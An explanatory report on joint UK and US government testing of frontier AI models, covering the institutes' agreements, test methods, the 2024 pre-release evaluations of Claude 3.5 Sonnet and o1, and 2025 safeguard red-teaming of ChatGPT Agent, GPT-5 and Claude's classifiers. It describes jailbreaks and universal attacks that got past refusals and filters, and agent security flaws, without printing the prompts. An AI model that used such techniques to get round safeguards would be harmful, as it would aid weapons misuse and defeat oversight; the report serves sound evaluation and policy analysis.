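# Joint government testing of frontier AI models: how much safety assurance it gives, and how to tell whether it has an effect

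## What joint government testing is and what it claims to do

In joint government testing, two or more governments examine the same AI model and share their methods or findings, even if each runs its own tests. The United Kingdom and the United States agreed to work this way in April 2024. The British testers belong to the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American testers belong to a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The companies that build the models take part voluntarily, and much of the work happens before the models are released to the public.

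Frontier models are general-purpose AI systems at or near the limit of what anyone has built, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, says the institute chooses to test systems likely to match or beat the state of the art in general ability. The institute uses the amount of computing that went into training as a rough guide, and concedes that this could miss some risky systems. The US government has used a narrower definition since June 2026. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a "covered frontier model" is one whose hacking ability crosses a threshold that federal agencies set in a classified process.

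Developers already test their own models, so the case for a government test rests on what a government can add. A government can test independently, whereas a company that grades its own product has a conflict of interest. Governments also hold much of the unpublished information needed to judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, such as which steps are hard and who is trying to take them. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* makes the same case from the developer's side, though the post announces Microsoft's own agreements with both governments and is likely to be polite about them. Governments also want the results for themselves, as early warning of what criminals and hostile states will soon be able to do. Testing before release leaves time to fix a problem or hold the model back.

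### Two institutions, five names

Both governments announced their institutes in November 2023. The British one began as the AI Safety Institute, within the science and technology department, and was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. By late 2026, it put its technical staff at over 100. In the UK government's release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers said that the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime and would leave aside bias and freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in the same release that its work "won't change". Those two statements are slightly at odds, but the narrowing seems to have been mild, because the institute's 2026 agreement with Microsoft still covers research on how conversational AI interacts with users in sensitive contexts.

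The American body has changed more. It started as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and was meant to advance "the science of AI safety". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits President Trump's directive to agencies to drop the term "artificial intelligence", which Tom's Hardware describes in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*.

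The centre's mandate changed along with its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also compares American systems with those of adversaries and represents US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. UK AISI's list of priorities has included AI systems that act on their own in ways that might limit human oversight. The American examples don't include this risk, and a strict reading of "demonstrable" might exclude it.

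The US centre is also the more fragile of the two. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. It is not yet established in law, though in June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would do so, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

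### The agreements

Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, signed the memorandum that joined the two institutes. According to the summary in the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods and infrastructure, to explore exchanges of staff, and to carry out at least one joint test "on a publicly accessible model". Such a model has already been released, so the memorandum gave neither institute access to unreleased models, and the companies had to provide that access. The two sides also agreed to share information only as far as national laws and contracts allow, so the terms a developer negotiates with one institute can limit what the other learns.

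On 29 August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave US AISI access to major new models before and after release. US AISI planned to work closely with its British partner to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes these memoranda as not legally binding.

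In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements, which MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies as those with OpenAI and Anthropic, to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The fullest public description of the terms is in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*:

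- CAISI evaluates models before release, can assess them again afterwards, and does research with the developers.
- Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. (A safeguard here is whatever stops a model from helping with a dangerous request, such as training to refuse or a filter on its answers. Testers who meet only refusals learn little about what the model could do.)
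- Testing can take place in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can join in through a group that CAISI convenes, the TRAINS Taskforce.

By then CAISI counted more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. But "frequently" allows for exceptions, and the count does not show how deep each evaluation went.

None of this is mandatory for developers. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the executive order that contains the hacking threshold. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the order asks companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release (an earlier draft had 90) and rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not released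 it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

How free the companies are in practice is open to dispute. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* cites the Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic as a sign that the government will apply pressure when it wants something. OpenAI has asked for mandatory pre-release testing by CAISI, which goes further than the order. The Decoder suspects mixed motives, since such a rule would favour large, well-funded companies.

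### One test from start to finish

*Early lessons* describes UK AISI's testing procedure in some detail, so a British test is the best example. The paper predates the institute's change of name, and parts of it describe what the institute aimed to do more than an established routine.

Before they see the AI model, the testers write a risk model, which describes how a particular kind of person could use something the AI can do to cause actual harm. They also choose tasks, scoring rules and points of comparison, and draft the report with blanks for the results. The institute compares this to preregistration in science. It says it prepares early because a release date may be close, leaving no time to design anything. Fixing the plan in advance also makes it harder to change the standard after seeing the results.

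The developer then gives the testers access to the model. Ideally it provides both the version it plans to release and a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse requests, and lets the testers switch safeguards on and off and train the model further. The developer's engineers share their own findings. UK AISI also wants a guarantee that the developer will not log the testers' sessions, because a developer that can read the questions could prepare its next model for them.

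Testers use the trial runs for elicitation, which means drawing out what the model can do. They vary the prompts and settings, give the model tools, look for ways round the safeguards, and build scaffolding, which is software that lets a model run commands and work through a long task in steps. The same model can look weak or strong depending on how well they do this. They practise on one set of tasks and measure on another, because a setup tuned to the real questions would inflate the score. Even so, UK AISI said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out as much capability as a motivated attacker would.

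The full runs draw on several kinds of test:

- An automated capability evaluation puts many questions or tasks to the model and has software mark the answers.
- An agent evaluation gives the model tools and a task of many steps, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must find a hidden item in a target computer system.
- A cyber range extends this to a simulated computer network, in which the model has to carry out an attack.
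- In expert red teaming, specialists spend time with the model and probe by hand for dangerous abilities or weak protections.
- A human uplift study compares how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.
- A safeguard test measures how well the protections hold when experts try to defeat them.

Because the quickest tests are also the least reliable, UK AISI planned to use them as a first screen. Automated testing takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A worrying result would lead to a second tier, with elicitation tailored to the model and some expert work, which takes another week or two. A large jump in ability would lead to a third tier, with full red teaming and perhaps a study on human subjects, which can last several weeks. Running all three in sequence would probably take longer than the 30 days in the American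 order.

Human experts score the results, or another AI model does so using a marking guide, and the testers check the model's marks against human ones. To interpret a score, they compare it with what people or earlier models achieved on the same tasks. Research directors and outside advisers review the work, and the institute reports to the developer before release. The developer then decides what to do. Any publication comes last, and NIST mentions no duty to publish in either of its announcements of the company agreements.

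### Shared, parallel and one-after-the-other testing

Two governments can share testing or test in parallel. In shared testing, they agree on common methods and pool their findings, as the 2024 memorandum envisaged. The memorandum referred to testing a publicly accessible model, but NIST describes one exercise by US AISI and UK AISI as "joint pre-deployment" work, which goes a step further. In parallel testing, each government has its own agreement with the developer and investigates its own questions. Microsoft's arrangements look parallel. It works with CAISI on methods for provoking unexpected behaviour and misuse, and with UK AISI on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. Parallel tests are joint only if the governments share findings or methods.

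One government may also start testing before another. The June 2026 order suggests this because, on Mondaq's reading, it gives the US government a head start of up to 30 days over "other trusted partners" as well as the public. If a developer counts a foreign institute among those partners, that institute starts later.

Differences in how joint tests are run affect how strong their evidence is. A finding is better supported when two teams reach it by separate methods than when only one team reaches it or both use the same flawed task. Shared methods make results easier to compare, but both teams will miss any problem those methods can't detect. A government that tests second may find a serious problem after the developer has settled its release plans.

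### Two claims: assurance and impact

People who defend government testing tend to conflate two claims. The first is that a test can show a model to be safe enough. Lutnick came close to saying this in May 2025. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that he described the need for somewhere to take the question "Is this a safe model?" and added that the government would not regulate. The second claim is that testing changes what people do, as when NIST speaks of agreements "driving voluntary product improvements".

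Safety assurance means justified confidence that a model, as people will actually use it, stays within a stated level of risk. It requires a limit, evidence, and an argument that the evidence shows the model stays within the limit. A car crash test has all three. Regulators set how much force a body may suffer in a given collision, engineers crash the car into a wall and measure the force on a dummy, and the argument is that the dummy resembles a person closely enough, the wall resembles a real accident, and the tested car is the same as the one in the showroom. The measurements can't show that the car is safe enough without a limit to compare them with and reasons to think they apply to people in real accidents.

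Frontier AI is short of all three. When UK AISI wrote *Early lessons*, it had only begun to identify capability thresholds, the levels of ability that should trigger protective action, and it was still calling for a shared standard. Test evidence is better at showing that a model can carry out an attack than that it can't, since the testers of a model that fails may simply have run out of time. The argument that test results apply to the public product is weaker if the developer adds web search or new tools after the test, because the public is then using a different system from the one tested. UK AISI concluded that the science was "too nascent" for its evaluations to serve as certification, so it was claiming less for its tests than one might expect from Lutnick's question.

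A test has an impact if it changes what developers, governments or defenders do. Suppose a surveyor reports a rotten roof beam in a house and the seller replaces it. The survey had no effect on the repair if the seller had already booked a builder to do it, but the new beam looks the same either way. Similarly, AI developers run their own tests and may already know about a flaw that a government reports to them, so a fix that follows a government test doesn't prove that the test caused it. A test can also affect others, such as a ministry that hardens its networks because of what it learned. The effect can be harmful if a clean report encourages a release that the developer would otherwise have delayed.

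Joint testing is said to provide assurance about a model's safety and to change what developers do, and either claim can be true without the other. A government test may lead a developer to fix an important flaw while leaving most of the model's risks unexamined. A very thorough test might justify real confidence but change nothing, because the developer had already reached the same conclusion.

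## The first joint tests: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024

In autumn 2024 US AISI and UK AISI jointly tested two models before release. Anthropic released the first, an upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 22 October, and OpenAI released the second, o1, on 5 December. The institutes published their findings after the releases, on 19 November and 18 December. Both models are weak by the standards of 2026. They failed most hacking tasks suited to someone with one to three years' experience in security, whereas UK AISI has since described models that complete a simulated multi-step cyber-attack.

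Anthropic kept the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its upgrade, so the testers distinguished the new Sonnet from the old Sonnet of June 2024. Alder reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* that UK AISI had tested the old Sonnet before its release and passed the results to the American institute, so only one government did the testing that time.

The autumn tests were only partly joint. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) calls the testing parallel, because the institutes ran "separate but complementary" tests. That is accurate for most of the work, since each institute chose its own tasks and did its own scoring. But they also worked together on methods and interpretation, and UK AISI gave the American team an attack prompt that both then used on the new Sonnet.

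### How the testers set up the new Sonnet

The test covered four domains: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. For most of it, the testers ran the model as a simple agent, described in the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI. Their software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything so far. The model wrote out some reasoning and proposed a command. The software ran the command on a sealed-off virtual computer, added the output to the record and sent it all back. This repeated until the model submitted an answer or ran out of steps. The tools included a command line, Python, a file editor and, for hacking tasks, Ghidra, a program that takes compiled software apart.

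Staff first ran the agent on practice tasks, reviewed what it did, and fixed problems that limited its performance. They still found faults after the full run. For example, UK AISI's Python tool was timing out, and the score improved once the testers repaired it. Making fixes after seeing the real tasks partly breaks the rule of practising on one set of tasks and measuring on another, but otherwise the testers would have counted their own bugs as the model's failures.

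The institutes compared the new Sonnet with the old one and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, all of which were already public. The comparison therefore showed roughly what the new model would add to what anyone could already use. The testers tuned their agents mainly for the two Sonnets, which made them less likely to miss a dangerous jump in the new model's capabilities but made small differences between Anthropic's models and OpenAI's harder to detect.

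### What they found

**Hacking.** US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from professional-level competitions. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and a challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. This scoring suits hacking because an attacker can see at once whether an attempt worked and try again if it didn't. The new Sonnet solved 32.5% of the challenges and the best reference model solved 35%.

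UK AISI used 47 challenges. Internal and outside experts had written 32 of them privately, which makes it less likely that the answers were in the model's training data. Experts rated each challenge by the kind of person who could solve it. At the "technical non-expert" level, such as a software engineer with little knowledge of security, US AISI and UK AISI report that the new Sonnet solved 90% of the challenges and the best reference model 82%. At the "apprentice" level (one to three years of professional experience), the new Sonnet solved 36% and the best reference model 29%. There were only 14 apprentice challenges, so the new Sonnet solved five and the reference model four.

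UK testers also worked by hand through three tasks that the model had failed. On one, which involved tampering with a website's login cookies, they gave it the right strategy and partly written code, but it still couldn't produce a working attack. On another, it made a correct plan but couldn't carry it out. Although it covers only three tasks, this is better evidence of a real limit than a failed automated run, because the testers had removed the obstacles one at a time.

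**Biology.** US AISI tested the new Sonnet on multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark on practical laboratory research that includes scores from PhD-level experts. The model did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could use biology software. It roughly matched them at reading tables and did clearly worse on cloning procedures, laboratory protocols and scientific figures.

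None of these questions dealt with weapons. The testers acknowledged that they had looked only at ordinary research tasks and had left out "unequivocally risky activities". UK AISI also tested biology but withheld its findings, and neither institute gave a reason. The secrecy is understandable, because a detailed account of where a model helps with pathogens might help someone make a weapon, but it meant that the public learned nothing about biological weapons from the test.

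US AISI tested software and AI development with nine tasks in which an agent had to make a machine-learning model better or faster. A score of 0% meant no improvement on the starting point, and 100% meant matching the best human result. The new Sonnet averaged 57%. The best reference model averaged 48% in the results summary and 46% in the detailed table, and US AISI found no statistically significant improvement over it. On UK AISI's tasks, the new Sonnet scored 66% for software engineering and 47% for general reasoning, compared with 64% and 35% for the best reference model.

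US AISI tested whether jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, could get round the safeguards of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It gave the model requests about hacking, chemical and biological weapons, drugs and other crimes, and had an AI grader score the answers from 1 (useless) to 5 (excellent). Without a jailbreak, 98% of the answers scored 1. With each of the four jailbreaks US AISI tried, at least half scored 4 or 5. In the summary it published with UK AISI, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, US AISI concluded that its jailbreaks got round the safeguards "in most cases".

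UK AISI reused a jailbreak it had developed against the old Sonnet, and it worked on the new Sonnet for 78% of one set of requests at the first try and for 98% within five tries. A basic template for attacking agents raised the share of harmful tasks that the new Sonnet went along with from 13% to 84%. US AISI and UK AISI had not tuned any of these attacks to the new model, so a determined attacker could probably have done better.

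This is the best-supported finding in the report. Both teams reached it using different graders and partly different attacks, and the effect was far too large to be noise. The graders were imperfect. The American one matched the staff score on only 32 of 50 sample answers, though it was within one point on 47. UK AISI mostly scored whether the model tried to help, not whether its answers were right. Neither team examined defences outside the model, such as monitoring accounts and banning users.

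### What changed for o1

The o1 test covered three domains but not safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) give no reason for this, but they tested an early version that lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public version, so a safeguard test would have shown little about the public version.

That early version of o1 also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff adjusted the prompts, added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, and reran the tests. They warned that a version better suited to tools might do better on many tasks. The faults still seem to have affected the results. In one set of tasks that required the model to use tools and notice if they were broken, the early o1 got 24% right, while o1-preview, its less advanced predecessor, got 73%.

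The reference models now included the new Sonnet, which was public by then. Both institutes kept most of their tasks, so the main results can be compared side by side. All figures are percentages.

| Test | New Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| UK AISI: hacking, non-expert level | 90 | 82 | 79 | 90 |
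| UK AISI: hacking, apprentice level | 36 | 29 | 36 | 46 |
| US AISI: improving machine-learning models | 57 | 48 | 48 | 49 |
| UK AISI: software engineering | 66 | 64 | 50 | 67 |
| UK AISI: general reasoning | 47 | 35 | 57 | 58 |

o1's only clear advance was in hacking. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes it as largely on a par with the reference models, apart from some extra ability in challenges that involve cryptography. UK AISI's figure for o1 on apprentice-level tasks is less certain than the table suggests. The technical report gives 46% in one place and 36% in another, and 36% isn't possible with the 13 tasks it reports.

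US AISI improved its methods in several ways. Security specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the hacking attempts and assessed how realistic the tasks were and what the model could do in practice. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. US AISI also removed the multiple-choice options from 200 of the biology questions and asked for open answers. Scores mostly fell, so some of the earlier success had probably come from ruling out wrong options. Many of o1's mistakes were tiny, such as answering 380 instead of 379. But o1 matched the human experts on the cloning questions when US AISI asked each one 20 times and took the most common answer. So the same model could look better or worse depending on how the testers asked.

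The British test of o1 was less thorough in one respect, since the report describes nothing like the hand-guided work on failed hacking tasks that UK AISI had done with the new Sonnet. US AISI and UK AISI list manual probing among the things they could have done with more time. UK AISI added that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's hacking ability.

### How much a small gap means

The new Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 public hacking challenges (32.5%), one fewer than the best reference model, which solved 14 (35%).

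The standard error measures how much a score would typically change if the testers drew a different 40 challenges of the same kind. For a success rate p on n tasks, it is roughly the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which here is √(0.325 × 0.675 / 40) ≈ 0.074, or about 7 percentage points. The gap between the two models is 2.5 points, about a third of one standard error, so it is too small to show which model is the better hacker. US AISI and UK AISI also describe the difference as smaller than the measurement error.

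This calculation is meant for models tested on separate sets of tasks, but these two were given the same 40. If those tasks were unusually hard, both scores would fall and the gap between them would barely change. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by using only the tasks on which the two models' results differed.

The old Sonnet was one of the two reference models that solved 14 challenges. It solved the same 13 as the new Sonnet plus one more, which it solved in one of ten attempts. The other 39 of the 40 challenges don't distinguish the models, so the whole gap comes from that one successful attempt. The standard error of the paired difference is about 2.5 percentage points, the same size as the gap, so there is still no evidence that either model was better.

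Pairing the results by task makes more of a difference for o1. It solved 18 challenges and the best reference model solved 14, a gap of 10 points. If the two sets of tasks had been independent, the standard error of that gap would be about 11 points and the result would look like noise. But US AISI and UK AISI found that o1 solved every challenge that any reference model solved, so it and the best reference model differed on only four challenges, all in o1's favour. The paired standard error is about 5 points, half the gap. If the two models were equally good, four differences would all favour the same model one time in eight. This is decent evidence that o1 was better, but it falls short of the usual standard of proof in science.

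Standard errors of this kind allow for the choice of tasks and leave out most other sources of error, such as the design of the agent. The December test shows how large these can be, because US AISI ran the older models again:

- On the hacking challenges the two Sonnets swapped places. The new one now solved 14 and the old one 13.
- On the machine-learning tasks the new Sonnet fell from 57% to 49%, and the old Sonnet fell from 46% to 30%.

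Anthropic had changed neither model. US AISI had changed the limits on messages and computing time in the machine-learning test, and its December averages cover eight tasks, although the text mentions nine. The old Sonnet's drop of 16 points is larger than the new Sonnet's November lead over the best reference model. That lead therefore reflects the test setup as well as any progress in AI research.

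### What the testers declined to conclude

Both technical reports open with a disclaimer. In the one on the new Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI write that nobody should take the results as indicating whether any system is "safe or appropriate for release". They explain that the tests covered a narrow set of domains, the methods were still developing, an updated version of the model might behave differently, and judging how likely and how serious a harm is takes information the tests didn't gather.

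The disclaimer is partly ordinary legal caution from public bodies, like the statement on the same page that naming a product doesn't endorse it, but it also describes the evidence accurately. The institutes supplied some of the evidence that safety assurance needs, but they set no threshold for passing or failing. For instance, they never specified how many of the 40 hacking challenges a model could solve before its developer should delay a release. The disclaimer also applies to bad results. The institutes had just shown that simple attacks defeat the new Sonnet's safeguards, but they declined to treat that as a sign that Anthropic shouldn't release the model.

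The tests instead compared new models with those already on the market. If a new model is no better at hacking than one that the public has used for months, its release probably won't add much danger. But this is reassuring only if the older models are acceptable, which these tests didn't establish either. Such comparisons can also miss gradual change, because each model could be indistinguishable from the one before it in a test with 40 tasks, and after several releases the latest could still be much more dangerous than the first.

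The institutes acknowledged that their testing was incomplete. They had a "limited period of access" but did not say how long it was (access periods can be compared for other tests). They expected users to discover better techniques after release, both for getting more out of the model and for breaking its safeguards. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on an effective altruism forum, had already made a similar point about UK AISI's June test, warning that users with more time might draw out dangerous abilities that the testers missed. It also infers that UK AISI had only shallow access, on the assumption that Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper.

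With more time and money, US AISI and UK AISI would have tried more designs for the agent and let it spend more on each task. Their runs cost much less than paying a person to do the same work, so the scores may understate what a well-funded attacker could get. They wanted harder hacking tasks on realistic networks, expert operators working alongside the model, and proper measurements of human performance on the same tasks. In biology, they suggested experiments comparing people's laboratory work with and without the model's help. For safeguards, they wanted more time to develop attacks and requests closer to those of real criminals.

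Better agents and bigger budgets would have brought the scores closer to what the model could do, but they wouldn't have shown how much harm would follow. The testers said that would take laboratory experiments and monitoring of how people use and misuse the model after release. Much of this evidence can't exist before release, which limits what pre-deployment tests can establish, however much time the developer allows. The institutes therefore planned more extensive tests after release.

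### Did either release change?

Both companies received the initial findings before they released their models, so the findings could have led to changes. The August 2024 agreements also provided for such changes, since NIST described them as covering research on how to reduce risks as well as measure them. When Anthropic signed, its co-founder Jack Clark said that working with US AISI "strengthens our ability to identify and mitigate risks", according to Alder. This was an expectation, since he said it before the joint tests.

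The tests of o1 found little to act on. The model looked much like others already on sale, apart from three cryptography puzzles. In the safety document it published on the day of the release, OpenAI (2024) mentions the government tests in one sentence, which says they are "not included in this report". The sentence gives no findings and doesn't attribute any change in the model to the tests. OpenAI's release rule didn't depend on the tests either. It allowed the company to release a model only if the model's risk score, after protective measures, was "medium" or lower, and the score came from the company's own framework (OpenAI, 2024).

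The new Sonnet is the better case for checking whether the testing had an effect, because its safeguards had failed and Anthropic could in principle have strengthened them. US AISI and UK AISI say they shared their findings but mention no response. Anthropic may have acted on the findings without telling anyone, or it may have learned nothing new from them. Both institutes described the weakness as consistent with earlier research on other models, and UK AISI's most successful jailbreak used a technique that was already public.

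Comparing the old and new Sonnets doesn't clearly show whether the new one resists jailbreaks better. UK AISI's jailbreak worked at the first try on 99% of one set of requests to the old model and on 78% of the same requests to the new one. But the testers had designed it for the old model, and they warned that an attack often works less well on a model it wasn't designed for. Another public attack worked better on the new Sonnet than on the old one, and a third worked worse.

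The testers could have checked whether the safeguards improved by repeating the same attacks on the public version after release and looking for a drop in the success rate. US AISI and UK AISI were already running the public version of the new Sonnet in December as a reference model for o1, but the o1 test didn't cover safeguards. Even a clear drop would not have shown whether Anthropic had planned the fix anyway. That would require a record of what the company knew before it received the findings and what it did afterwards, and records of fixes begin to appear only with the safeguard tests of 2025.

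The two reports document changes only to the testing itself. UK AISI reworded a prompt after finding that its ambiguity made the new Sonnet submit correct answers in the wrong format. US AISI had used only multiple-choice questions but added some open-ended ones within a month. It also brought in security specialists to read the hacking attempts.

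## Safeguard tests at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that CAISI and UK AISI had found in their products, and what the companies had done about them. There was no such record for the 2024 tests, so nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether it had fixed the safeguards that the institutes had defeated.

By 2025, the testers had also moved from briefly examining nearly finished models to attacking a product's safeguards over several months while the developer fixed them.

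One of the systems tested was ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses websites and runs software for its user. OpenAI had no firm evidence that it could help a novice make a biological weapon, but chose to treat it as if it could. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes several layers of protection. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast filter then picked out anything to do with biology, and a second AI model read that material and decided whether the user could see it. On deliberately hard examples, this second model caught 84% of what it should have. OpenAI could also ban users who kept making dangerous requests. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are similar filters that screen what goes into and comes out of Claude. They are trained on a written set of rules about what is allowed.

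Testers of such systems look mainly for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on many requests. Making a weapon takes a long series of questions, so one harmful answer is of little use to an attacker. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at UK AISI, Davies (2025) compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that keeps producing harmful and accurate answers. Anthropic likewise worries most about jailbreaks that extract detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field.

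### What the testers found and what the companies fixed

The details come from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), and the system cards, or safety documents, that OpenAI published for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

| Weakness | Tester | Access | Seriousness | Time to fix | Fixed before release? |
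|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | Early access, then the public product | Attacker could control the agent's computer and pose as the user | One business day or less | No |
| Seven universal attacks on ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards | UK AISI, perhaps with CAISI | Prototypes, the filter's reasoning, internal policy | Worked on early versions of the product | Not stated | Yes, according to OpenAI |
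| One universal attack on GPT-5's biological safeguards | UK AISI | As above | Got past every layer | Not stated | No |
| Five kinds of weakness in the classifiers protecting Claude | CAISI and UK AISI, not separated | Prototypes, unprotected models, design documents, live filter scores | Included several universal jailbreaks | Not stated | Unclear |

CAISI's staff first thought that OpenAI's other defences made the two security flaws useless to an attacker. They then found that these ordinary software flaws became dangerous when combined with a weakness in the AI agent itself. Their demonstration attack worked about half the time. People were already using the product when OpenAI fixed the problem. OpenAI says the fix came within one business day of the report but doesn't give the date.

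UK AISI's work on biological misuse began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The UK AISI and OpenAI teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. OpenAI says it received more than a dozen detailed reports over this period, which probably include the attacks in the table. It responded to some with engineering changes, to others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by retraining its filters. Some of the problems were mundane, such as configuration errors that had left some content unchecked.

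The GPT-5 result is the least flattering to OpenAI. UK AISI found several ways around the model's trained refusals, and the filters flagged the resulting outputs. But one attack got past all the safeguards, and OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 system card that it was still patching that attack. It released the model anyway, arguing that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account.

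That argument relies on the ban system, which OpenAI had switched off for UK AISI so that the testers could keep working. So UK AISI's attack couldn't show whether bans would have stopped a real attacker. OpenAI had tested the ban system separately on ChatGPT Agent, with two days of traffic from attackers OpenAI had hired. The system queued all the active attackers for review, and staff banned them. This is useful evidence, but OpenAI ran and reported the test itself, and two days is a short trial.

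The five kinds of weakness in Anthropic's classifiers were all failures to recognise harmful content. Anthropic patched some of them. In response to one universal jailbreak, it redesigned the safeguard to deal with the whole class of attack. In September it was still using another universal jailbreak, which the testers had produced with an automated system, to improve its defences. Anthropic gives no dates for any of this work.

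### Why the fixes may be evidence of impact

The fix for ChatGPT Agent's two security flaws is the one least likely to have happened without government testing. OpenAI describes the flaws as novel, and it would be quite a coincidence if the company had independently planned to fix both on the day after CAISI reported them. The argument that testing had an effect therefore depends largely on the short delay between report and fix.

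The same reasoning is weaker for Anthropic's redesign. Anthropic, which made the decision, writes that the jailbreak prompted the redesign. But without dates, an outsider can't rule out that engineers already wanted to rebuild the system and the jailbreak convinced Anthropic to go ahead. UK AISI's work with OpenAI falls between these two cases, because the system card at least shows that OpenAI had received and patched seven attacks by 17 July.

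These accounts are evidence that testing changed the safeguards, but none of them describes a company delaying or cancelling a release because of what the governments found.

### How the four accounts compare

The governments published much less than the companies and referred readers to the companies for the findings. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, published on the same day as the company posts, confirms that both developers provided deep access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), which followed on 25 September, attributes "concrete security improvements" to CAISI's work in partnership with UK AISI.

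The four accounts provide only two sources of detail. In 2024 the institutes published success rates and sample sizes, while the companies wrote almost nothing. In 2025 the companies described fixes but gave few numbers, although publishing the success rate before and after a fix would have given attackers very little information.

The accounts also leave it unclear how closely the two institutes worked together. In its post, OpenAI credits CAISI with the product security work and UK AISI with testing the biological safeguards, but its system cards show that CAISI tested safeguards too. Anthropic lists both institutes' findings together.

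All four authors had an interest in describing a success, because the companies sell the products and the institutes have to justify their budgets. *Our 2025 year in review*, by UK AISI's director (Beaumont, 2025), lists the "dozens of vulnerabilities" from the institute's biological work with OpenAI and Anthropic among its ten achievements of the year. Companies can also choose which flaws to write about, and they are more likely to choose ones they have fixed. But OpenAI admitted that an attack on GPT-5 had beaten every layer of safeguards, and a company wouldn't invent that to look good. I am more confident that the flaws existed than that the fixes were complete.

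The press coverage doesn't fill this gap. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* mostly summarises the company posts. Unlike them, it reports that OpenAI's engineers, not CAISI's, at first believed the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were harmless. If that were right, OpenAI would already have known about the flaws, and CAISI would have shown that they mattered. But OpenAI's post is the first-hand source, and it attributes the mistake to CAISI.

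### Who else would have found the flaws

OpenAI's own team and several cybersecurity organisations had attacked ChatGPT Agent before its release, but the two flaws CAISI found were still there afterwards. Those testers had focused on ways to steal users' data, so they may not have been looking for attacks like CAISI's. An outside researcher could have found the flaws later, since the product was public and CAISI had used ChatGPT Agent to help with its own search. CAISI's report therefore probably led OpenAI to fix the flaws sooner, but there is no way to tell whether by days or months.

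For the biological safeguards there is a better comparison, because other teams attacked GPT-5 before its release too. OpenAI's system card gives their results:

- FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 80 hours over one week. It found a possible way past the filters, but the quality of the answers dropped substantially.
- Nineteen contractors with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three of these contained information of practical use for a weapon, and that its filter would have blocked all three.
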